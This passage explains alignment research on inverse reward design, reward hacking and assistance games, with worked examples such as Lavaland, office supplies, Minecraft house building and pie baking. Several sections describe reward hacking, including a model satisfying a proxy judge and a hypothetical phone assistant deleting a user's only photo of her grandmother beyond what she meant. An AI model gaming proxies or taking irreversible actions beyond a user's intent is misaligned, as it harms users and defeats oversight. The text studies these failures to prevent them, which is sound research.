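| 0 | +4 |
| +1 | +5 |
| Average (−3) | +1 |

Rob should cross if it goes by the average but not if it goes by the worst case. Both rules use the same posterior, which gives no reason to prefer either, so somebody has to choose a rule for Rob.

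The obvious rule is to maximise expected reward, but an appendix to the 2017 paper explains why this wastes the inference. For any route,

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ),

so the route with the highest expected reward is simply the best route under the average weights. A robot that is certain the lava weight is −3 would drive across the lava just as readily as Rob, which thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the weight is −10. Rob has gone to some trouble to keep track of three possibilities, and its behaviour is no different.

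The uncertainty does matter if Rob can learn more before choosing a route. Suppose it could ask Alice for the true weight without losing any points. It would go round if the answer were −10 and cross otherwise, for an expected gain of (0 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 3 points, compared with 1 point for crossing without asking. The robot that is certain of −3 would expect to gain nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to dealing with misspecified objectives, but the robot in their experiments could not ask any. They made the planner risk-averse instead.

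### Planning for the worst case

Their planner draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and looks for a route that does well under the worst of them. It can take the worst case over the whole route,

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ),

or separately at each step,

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the state at step t. The second version is more cautious because it can use a different reward function at every step. Suppose a shortcut crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both new to Rob, and saves 12 points. Rob has drawn two reward functions. One scores lava −10 and ice +1, and the other has these the other way round. Over the whole route, the two cells cost 9 points under either function, so Rob takes the shortcut and comes out 3 points ahead. Step by step, it counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, and avoids the shortcut, although neither reward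 function dislikes both.

In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust despite this apparent flaw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the step-by-step planner does not need a single sampled reward function that penalises both lava and ice. A finite sample may not contain one, though it probably contains some function that penalises lava and some function that penalises ice.

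Under worst-case planning, the number of samples also affects how cautious the robot is. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell links the method to value-at-risk, a financial measure that uses a low percentile of the possible outcomes instead of the absolute worst. If a disastrous reward function has a posterior probability of 1%, it has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10 samples and a 63% chance of appearing in 100. Someone who draws more samples to make the inference more accurate therefore also makes the robot more cautious, perhaps unintentionally.

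Comparing worst cases also requires choosing a reference point, the option whose reward counts as zero. Adding a constant to every route's reward never changes which route has the highest expected reward, but it can change the worst case if the constant differs from one reward function to the next. In the table above, going round counts as zero under all three weights, so the worst case for crossing is −6 and Rob goes round. If crossing counts as zero instead, with the same posterior and rule, going round is worth +6, −4 or −5. Its worst case is then −5, so Rob crosses the lava. Rob will always choose the reference option unless another option beats it under every reward function in the sample.

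The training data can't settle which reference point is right, since the posterior is the same for all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting state counts as zero. A robot that is very unsure then tends to stay where it is.
- The average features from training count as zero, so an unsure robot falls back on behaving as it would have in training.
- Each reward function is adjusted for the total reward available under it, so that a route does well if it compares favourably with the alternatives.

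The second did best in their comparison, probably because the test maps were much like the training maps and a familiar kind of route was usually available. This default might be of little use on a map where every route was unfamiliar. Choosing a reference point amounts to deciding what the robot should do when it doesn't know what its designer wants.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared how often a robot entered a lava cell when it took the proxy literally and when it inferred a posterior, by either approximation, and then planned for the worst case.

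In the two simpler versions, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. One version tested side effects. Lava had its own feature but never appeared in training. The other version tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, so a reward function based on either would produce the same behaviour there. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava. The cautious robot gave weight to both possibilities and went to a target on which the sensors agreed. In both versions, the robots with a posterior entered lava less often than the literal one.

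These versions are artificial, because a designer who has not thought of lava will not have built a feature for it. In two harder versions, the robot received only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, with nothing for lava. In one, the experimenters used 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains to fit a linear reward directly to the raw numbers. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the scores to the labels.

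With raw numbers, the results were much like those in the simpler versions. The robot avoided lava although it had no concept of lava, because many reward functions fitted the training terrain equally well and some of them gave the strange cells low scores. With the classifier, every method did much worse. The literal robot had a fair chance of meeting at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as a target. The inference also did worse, because the labels had discarded some of the information that made lava look unusual. This is perhaps the more useful result for engineers, who often build systems with a classifier in the middle.

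Lavaland favoured caution. Its only unfamiliar terrain was deadly and covered a twentieth of the map, so a robot could usually avoid it with a short detour. A simple rule against entering unfamiliar cells should also have worked well. The experiments also didn't involve human reward designers, and in the simpler versions the proxy was a reward function picked at random.

### What the method leaves out

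Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids unforeseen good things as well as bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. In the small case, changing the +1 to +100 would raise the average weight to +30, but the worst-case rule would still send Rob round. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often unfamiliar things are dangerous where the robot works, which can't be learned from the posterior.

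The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot has. If Rob's features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, probably no set of weights would match what Alice thinks of grass, dirt and lava. The posterior would then be spread over reward functions that were all wrong, and even the most pessimistic of them might not penalize lava more than the others did.

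The model of the designer is also simple. It treats her mistakes as random and independent, so it does not account for a designer who habitually forgets the same kind of thing. Like every inference of this type, it depends on an assumption about how a person turns wants into choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation alone cannot supply that assumption. The assumption here is easier to defend than most, because designers test their reward functions and fix what goes wrong. It is weaker for a designer who tested in a hurry, or who tolerated odd behaviour because she couldn't find the cause.

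Finally, the robot has to solve planning problems repeatedly during inference, which is slow even in small worlds. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell said that current Bayesian methods could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough in systems advanced enough to threaten humanity. He still thought that tracking it would improve nearer-term systems.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

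In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell argues that writing a reward function is often the easiest way for a person to describe good behaviour, even if the robot won't take the function literally. For example, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by controlling each motor. Inverse reward design also makes the designer's task much easier, because she has to get the incentives right only for the environment in front of her, rather than for every environment the robot may ever enter.

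Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, took this further. Designers normally adjust one reward function until it works in all their test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and treated each one as a separate piece of evidence:

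P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ).

They tested this on people recruited online. In one study, 30 participants set rewards for a grid world by moving sliders. In another, 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Across the two studies, people needed 51.4% less time on average when they worked on one environment at a time. In new environments, the resulting behaviour had 69.8% less *regret*, which is its shortfall from the best achievable. The grid-world participants also found this approach easier, with an average rating of 5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale.

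Some of that improvement might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than the division into parts. Ratner and colleagues checked by applying the same inference to the rewards that people had written for all the environments at once. This helped in the grid world, but separate design still performed much better.

The advantage was smaller in a wider range of conditions, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was greatest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain, and it nearly disappeared when each contained only two or all five. In environments where few reward functions produce the right behaviour, people find it harder to hit on one, but the robot learns more when they do. In all these studies, participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the experiments measured how well people can translate a known aim into weights. They did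 not test how well people can work out what they want, which Alice also had to do.

The robot in these studies planned with the average of the posterior. Ratner and colleagues say that this disregards uncertainty, so the gains came from better inference rather than from caution. If the environment had contained something like lava that the designer's rewards did not cover, their robot would have acted on the average of its prior.

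*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) has the system ask the designer questions. In its example, the designer of a flight-shopping assistant would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a reward that counts only the price, sees the assistant choose a $6 flight with a stopover, and adds a penalty for stops. The assistant now picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one, and the next time it shops, it buys a cheap overnight ticket.

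Ordinary inverse reward design would not have helped her much, because it learns from her final reward function only that the $7 flight was the best one available, not how she ranks the others. Mindermann and colleagues therefore have the system offer her a choice between two reward functions that are both wrong. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the system learns that she minds flying overnight more than paying an extra $2. The system selects each question to maximise the mutual information between her answer and the true reward, so it favours questions whose answers she would know but it cannot predict.

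In simulations with 20 questions, a system that offered small sets of reward functions did better in new environments than one that offered the full range, after as few as five questions. The full range was more informative at the start, when the system was still identifying the best behaviour. Small sets were better later, for comparing the second-best options. The simulated designers answered according to the same formula that the system used to interpret them, with the same β, and real designers' answers will not fit that formula as well.

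In one of these experiments, Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a true reward that depended on combinations of features, while the system assumed a weighted sum of individual features. The system became nearly certain about the reward but still performed poorly in new environments. Worst-case planning would have helped little, because it guards only against possibilities that the posterior still includes. The system did much better when it considered rewards with combinations of features, even though its questions to the designer were still about simple weighted sums.

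Questions of this kind do not solve the original problem either. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their system cannot infer the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, such as lava, because all of its questions are about behaviour in that environment. They suggested also designing the environments so that a missing feature would appear in one of them, but somebody would first have to think of that feature.

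### Prompts as proxies

Recent work on language models starts from the same gap between the stated and the intended objective, and much of it deals with how hard or how cautiously a system should optimise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) considers models that use a proxy reward to select their answers. Selecting more strongly may improve the answers at first, but beyond a "hacking threshold" it makes them worse by the true standard. Under fairly general conditions, there is at most one turning point. A system could stop there without a theory of what the designer meant, but somebody would need a measure of true quality to find it.

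Other proposals make the caution depend on where the proxy may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens learning wherever the proxy is likely to differ widely from the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and optimises for performance under unfavourable true rewards consistent with that correlation. This resembles the worst-case planner in Lavaland, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived their set of possible rewards from the environment for which the designer wrote the proxy. By contrast, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the system acts.

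The environment a person had in mind matters just as much when that person is a user typing a prompt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the prompt as a proxy reward and the user's unstated intent as the true one. An agent can follow the prompt exactly and still violate the intent, because the prompt leaves out some requirements, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives she had already rejected.

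Suppose the user with the cluttered phone is looking at 30 holiday pictures and types "delete the blurry ones". The assistant applies this to her whole library, where one of the blurriest pictures is the only one she has of her grandmother. The instruction was a fine description of what she wanted done with the holiday pictures. But if the assistant reads it as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, it can infer very little about what she wants done with the rest of the library, because she would have typed the same words whether or not she cared about old portraits.

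That reading would be harder to turn into a calculation for a phone assistant than for Rob. Rob knows which environment Alice tested, which reward functions she could have written and how it would have behaved under each. The assistant has to guess which pictures the user had in mind and what else she might have typed. If it wrongly assumes she was thinking of the whole library, it will take her not mentioning the portrait as a sign that she doesn't want that picture.

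## Assistance games: learning the goal while helping

The phone assistant told to "delete the blurry ones" could reduce its uncertainty by starting work. It could move two blurry holiday pictures to the recovery folder and see whether the user puts either back before deciding what to do next. If she knows it is watching, she might put one back straight away to show it what she meant. She would then be choosing her actions partly to teach the assistant, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for.

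In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the original form of the assistance game. In this game, a human and a robot act in the same world. Both aim to maximize the human's reward function, but only the human knows it at the start.

### The parts of the game

The formal definition is a list of components:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩.

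Hadfield-Menell's group illustrated assistance games with a small example in which a person wants paperclips and staples in a proportion the robot doesn't know. She makes two items, and then the robot makes a much larger batch.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples she owns, and which turn it is |
| A_H | The human's actions | Two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
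| A_R | The robot's actions | 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current one and both actions | The new items join the pile |
| Θ | Possible values of θ, which only the human sees | Numbers from 0 to 1 |
| r | The reward both players receive, which depends on θ | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities, which both players know | No items, and every θ equally likely |
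| γ | How much later rewards count | 1, so both turns count in full |

In each round, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards, so the robot can't use the rewards to infer θ.

Although the definition doesn't require it, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows more about θ earns more of the reward they share. The user in the earlier model by Fern and colleagues has no such reason to teach.

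### Two players, one planning problem

Planning for two players with private information is usually very hard, since each has to consider everything the other may have seen. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to replace the two players with one. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below one half, and paperclips otherwise". The human applies the rule to her own θ and acts. The coordinator sees what she did and updates the posterior b over θ:

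b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, θ).

This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in the example of the traveller's booking, except that the probability of the human's choice comes from the rule the human is following instead of an assumed formula. That rule is part of the solution.

The coordinator's task is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which is a Markov decision process with part of the state hidden. Each state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| states. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward.

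It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior, which makes the posterior a *sufficient statistic*. If two histories lead to the same state and posterior, the robot can act the same way after both. The travel assistant would have to remember its 76% probability but not the booking that produced it.

The reduced problem can still be enormous. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from in every round. The solution also describes what the human and robot could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human saw θ. A designer can program the robot to follow its half of such an agreement but can't program the person. If two signals would work equally well and each player expects a different one, signaling may do more harm than good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues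 left this coordination problem to later work.

### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies game, the robot moves last, so nothing it learns afterwards can help. Its best choice is the one with the highest reward at m, the average θ under its posterior, just as Rob's best route was the best one under the average weights. 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50, so the mixed batch is best only when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

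Suppose the person acts as she would if the robot weren't there. She makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples.

Now let her θ be 0.49, which means that she wants staples only slightly more than paperclips.

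| She makes | Reward from her items | The robot makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's. She also does better making one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). The robot has no reason to change its responses when she does this, because the average θ in that range is still 0.5.

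The benefit is small on average, since it affects only about 11% of the values θ might take. Averaged over all of them, the total rises from 69 to 69.27. If the robot had known θ from the start, the average would have been only slightly higher, at 69.28.

The example matters because much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a demonstrator simply does the task as well as possible. A robot that assumes this gives the person a reason to behave differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly.

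They also tried this in a simulated grid, where the human steered for the first half and the robot moved alone for the second. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot's regret was lower after teaching demonstrations. It did best when it assumed that the human was fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration, and if it expected perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many reward functions that predicted the same path.

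### Building houses in Minecraft

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the human can see the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block, counting air, and there are over 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point whenever either one places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point for each mistake.

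Laidlaw's group first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from rewards. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, early in training it mainly learned that placing blocks usually lost points, so it ended up doing almost nothing. They think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

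AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how well the game will go from each position. AssistanceZero's network also estimates the probability of each type of block at every place in the finished house and predicts the human's next action.

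The planner uses these outputs to simulate what might happen. It tries an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predictions, and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

r̂ = Σ p̂(θ | h′) × r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where h′ is the history of the game including the new actions. If the network gives a 70% chance that a cell should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40% it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere until the human's building makes the plan clearer.

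Training and testing an assistant takes far more games than people could play, so simulated humans played instead. The table gives average results with two of these simulated humans, on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates recorded players | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
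| Imitates recorded players | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitates recorded players | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates and plans ahead | Pretrained only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | Pretrained and fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitates and plans ahead | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

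Like a code-completion tool, the pretrained assistant predicts what the human will do next and does it when it is confident. The fine-tuned version also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. Together they stand in for part of the usual process of training language models. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant on human feedback about its actions, because they thought people would find it hard to judge individual moves in such a game.

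The choice of simulated human made a large difference to how helpful the assistant was. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with them. A model that chose actions to maximise reward, with some noise, predicted people's actions poorly and had finished 79% of a house after three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Pure imitation predicted single actions better but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 26% after three minutes. Assistants trained with models of this kind were the most helpful, and those trained with reward maximisers did worst. Noisy reward maximisation may still be good enough for interpreting a single choice, such as a flight booking.

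Sixteen people each built a house under four conditions, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

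This is good evidence that an assistant can help real people in a large assistance game. But the participants had a plan of the house in front of them, as the definition requires, and everyone who used the assistant had the same kind of goal.

### What an efficient algorithm can promise

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler kind of game that two players repeat over T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Her preference may change between rounds, and the players may start without a common language.

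They measure success by comparing the players with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward obtained).

Their algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, with regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and the average reward eventually reaches at least about 63% of what the best pair would earn. The regret falls to roughly √T if the players agree beforehand on a code that the human can use to tell the assistant to change its policy. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret per round from 0.1 to 0.01.

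The 63% comes from the structure of the problem. An assistant's policy is like a menu, with one response for each thing the human might do. She knows θ, so she picks the item that suits her best, and the menu is worth

V_θ(menu) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ),

where a_A is the assistant's response to a_H and the maximum is over the items on the menu. Another item never makes the menu worse, but it helps less when the menu already has many good items. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*, and it allows an algorithm to find a fairly good menu without trying them all. With 20 actions for each player, there would be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, menus to try.

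Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in all such games unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. This limit applies to the worst case, so an algorithm could still do much better in a game with a convenient structure, such as one in which most houses have walls and a roof.

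The positive result depends on two conditions that may not hold for a household assistant. First, the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas in the original game it had to infer the reward. Second, the human has to run an algorithm that works out good pairs of policies and switches between them only rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. A person will not do this, though a program could. The assistant's part is simpler. It runs a separate learning procedure for each thing the human might do and never forms a posterior over her preferences.

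### Settling the goal in one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games that need no long learning period, because the human's first informative action can reveal her goal completely. In its example, a person and a robot start with a stack of two blocks and take turns adding one block each. The person wants one of two shapes. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top.

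An ordinary inverse method asks what a person building alone would do. For the wide shape, she would have to place a block at the side. For the tall shape, she could begin with either block, so she would start at the side half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is p, it becomes

2p / (1 + p)

after she places a block at the side. If p was 25%, it rises to only 40%. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. If she had started on top instead, the robot would have completed the tall shape as well. Whenever p is below one third, she has no way to get the wide shape, however rationally the robot believes she is acting.

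In the *pragmatic-pedagogic* method, the robot models a person who knows how the ordinary robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes, and who chooses her block accordingly. With p at 25%, a noise parameter β of 1 for the ordinary robot, and one point gained or lost for each correct or incorrect block, her choices have the following values.

| She wants | Value of placing at the side | Value of placing on top |
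|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, she should now start on top, because the ordinary robot can then infer her goal with certainty and is less likely to make a mistake. She loses nothing by doing this, since either order is equally good for the tall shape. Starting at the side therefore means she wants the wide shape, and a robot that reasons this way helps her build it. When each goal has its own signal that the person can give without loss, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game. The computation time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

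The pragmatic robot does worse when the person isn't signalling. In the same example, someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't think about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. With such people it would be wrong in 37.5% of games, compared with 25% for the ordinary robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* acknowledges that earlier researchers have criticised pragmatic robots on similar grounds, but argues that the pragmatic robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. That is true in the example, because someone who has seen the robot make this mistake can start on top next time, whereas someone who wants the wide shape can't correct the ordinary robot this way. So far, the method has been tested in a simulation with blocks and no human participants.

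### When the person is still finding out

In all these games, the human knows θ from the start, but people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot helping someone organise a desk while she is still experimenting with the layout.

They model this as a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the person asks for an option, and the robot provides either that option or another. She experiences the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

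If she already knew what she liked and only occasionally asked for the wrong thing, the robot could provide whatever she had requested most often, but this can fail badly if she is still learning. She might try a new desk layout once, on a bad day, and go back to the old one. The robot counts her requests and sets up the old layout every morning, so neither of them finds out that the new one is better. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck with the worse option forever.

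They then trained robots to help several kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds, with four options that each gave a reward of 0 or 1. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the person chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
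| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew her preferences was worse than no robot in four of the five cases. The small loss in the last row, where the robot had the correct model, came from imperfect training.

The person in the second row is a poor learner by herself because she abandons good options after a single failure. But she is very easy to help, since the robot can infer from each request whether the last option succeeded. In theory, a robot helping her can do as well as the best possible learner with direct access to the rewards. Across the learners the researchers tested, the robot generally did better when the person's choices carried more information about which option was best.

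In a version where the robot moved first and could either choose an option or let the person choose, it learned to work in three stages. It tried various options so that she could experience them, watched what she then chose, and provided the one she seemed to like best. A robot that assumed she already knew her preferences skipped the first stage. The people were simulated, followed simple rules, and never objected when the robot overrode a request. A real person who has asked for her old desk layout may be displeased if the robot tries a different one instead.

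In the bandit, each option still has a fixed reward, which the person discovers by trying it. A more basic objection is that people may not have a complete reward function to discover. Their preferences are fairly clear in familiar situations, but they are based on simplified pictures of the world that may conflict or fail to cover an unfamiliar case. Some process of reflection would then have to construct a complete reward function, and different processes could give different results.

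Suppose an assistant asks someone what she really wants. She says money, and when asked whether she is sure, she says yes. If the assistant assumes that she knows her own reward function, her second answer is close to proof that she wants money. If it assumes that "money" is shorthand for various things that usually go with money, it has reason to ask more, such as whether she would want a fortune that she couldn't spend and that made everybody despise her. Her answers might not be consistent, but at least the assistant would not try to maximise her bank balance.

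In an assistance game, θ is drawn at random before the first move, and nothing the players do can change it. But if the person's answer depends partly on which questions she hears, the assistant is helping to create the standard by which it is scored. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change between rounds, but their guarantee requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds. Their guarantee does not cover an assistant that influences its user's preferences, though that case differs somewhat from the adversarial one.

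The assumption is often harmless for ordinary tasks. The builders in Minecraft knew what house they were building, and a traveller usually knows whether she has to be in Chicago by noon. The assumption is harder to defend for broader requests, such as when someone asks an assistant to manage her savings or help her choose a career.

### Does a trained network play the game?

The theory's other assumption is that the robot keeps a posterior over θ and plans with it. Engineers can't write such a robot directly with deep learning. Training searches for settings of a neural network that score well on the training examples, and the resulting network controls what the robot does. Many different networks could score equally well. Some might remain uncertain about what the user wants and learn from her behaviour, while others might rely on habits that happen to work on those examples. The two kinds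 could behave very differently in a new situation, and engineers couldn't tell from the training score which kind they had.

On this view, assistance games suit a system with explicit goals and planning better than a very large network trained end to end. An engineer who tried to ensure that the network reasoned as the game prescribes would run into the same problems as the rest of alignment research. The framework may also apply more clearly to deployment than to training. During deployment, the assistant can interpret a user's actions and accept their corrections. Most training data comes without a person taking part, so it is less clear how to apply the framework there.

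AssistanceZero answers part of this doubt. It is a deep network that learned inside an assistance game, with a simulated human as the other player. One of its outputs is trained to predict the human's goal, and the planner is built to use that prediction. The assistant stopped being useful without the network's memory of earlier moves, so it did depend on what it had learned from watching the human.

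Other results from the same experiments support the doubt. An assistant trained with PPO in the same game, with the same shared reward, learned hardly anything about helping, so the right objective was not enough to produce a helpful assistant. Adding a goal-prediction exercise to its training didn't solve the problem either. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off AssistanceZero's search after training and let the network choose actions directly, it did just as well, completing 80.2% of the house with less computing. But the assistant was then no longer choosing actions by explicitly calculating over possible goals. The network had learned to act much as the planner did on houses from the same collection as those in training, and nobody has shown that it would do so with a very different kind of building.

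Laidlaw and colleagues have only proposed a way to apply assistance games to language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because it would be rewarded for the whole conversation instead of a single answer. It would also have less reason to mislead the user, since the judge would know the real task. But the judge's verdict would still be a proxy reward, and an assistant could learn to satisfy the judge without learning to find out what a user wants.

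## Learning before acting compared with learning while acting

In an assistance game, the AI uses a single policy both to learn what the person wants and to help her get it. Many other systems have a *two-phase design*, in which they first learn a reward function and then act to maximise it. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the robot normally watches complete demonstrations of a task and later does the task by itself, without anyone there to learn from.

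*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues for joining the learning and acting phases. Rohin Shah, the first author of the study with the vase and the purple door, wrote it with several colleagues and explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. The argument compares ideal versions of the two designs and leaves aside how to build them.

### Starting the pie before knowing the filling

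In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't talk to it. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. But the crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make that first, ask Alice when she comes home, and then add the filling.

We can illustrate this plan's value with invented numbers. The robot starts at four o'clock and Alice gets home at six. The crust takes an hour, and so do the filling and baking. The right pie is worth 10 to her, a wrong one is worth 1, and each hour she waits subtracts 2. All three fillings are equally likely.

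| Plan | Pie ready at | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and bake at once | 6:00 | 4 |
| Find out the filling, then start | 8:00 | 6 |
| Make the crust, ask, then finish | 7:00 | 8 |

A two-phase robot can follow either of the first two plans but not the third, which has the robot ask a question partway through the physical work and relies on an answer it expects but doesn't have yet. The robot's planner starts only after the learning is over, and asking is not one of the planner's actions.

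Shah and his co-authors concluded that the common suggestion of alternating between the phases doesn't work, because the two modules still don't communicate. Even if the system switched every ten steps, say, the acting module would plan as if no more learning would happen. At five o'clock it would fill the crust with its best guess at what the person wants, unless the switch back to learning happened to come at that moment.

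Joining the phases also helps the robot choose its questions. A household robot whose only job is to learn Alice's reward function might reasonably ask when she likes to have dinner and what colour she would paint her house, since both answers would be informative about her reward function. But to tell which answers will matter, the robot has to predict what it will do, and a two-phase design leaves that to the planner, which starts only after learning ends. In a joint design, the robot can wait to ask about paint until the house might need painting.

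Finally, the assistant can learn from what people do during the task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can get out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A two-phase robot could watch her bake a whole cake and help with the next one.

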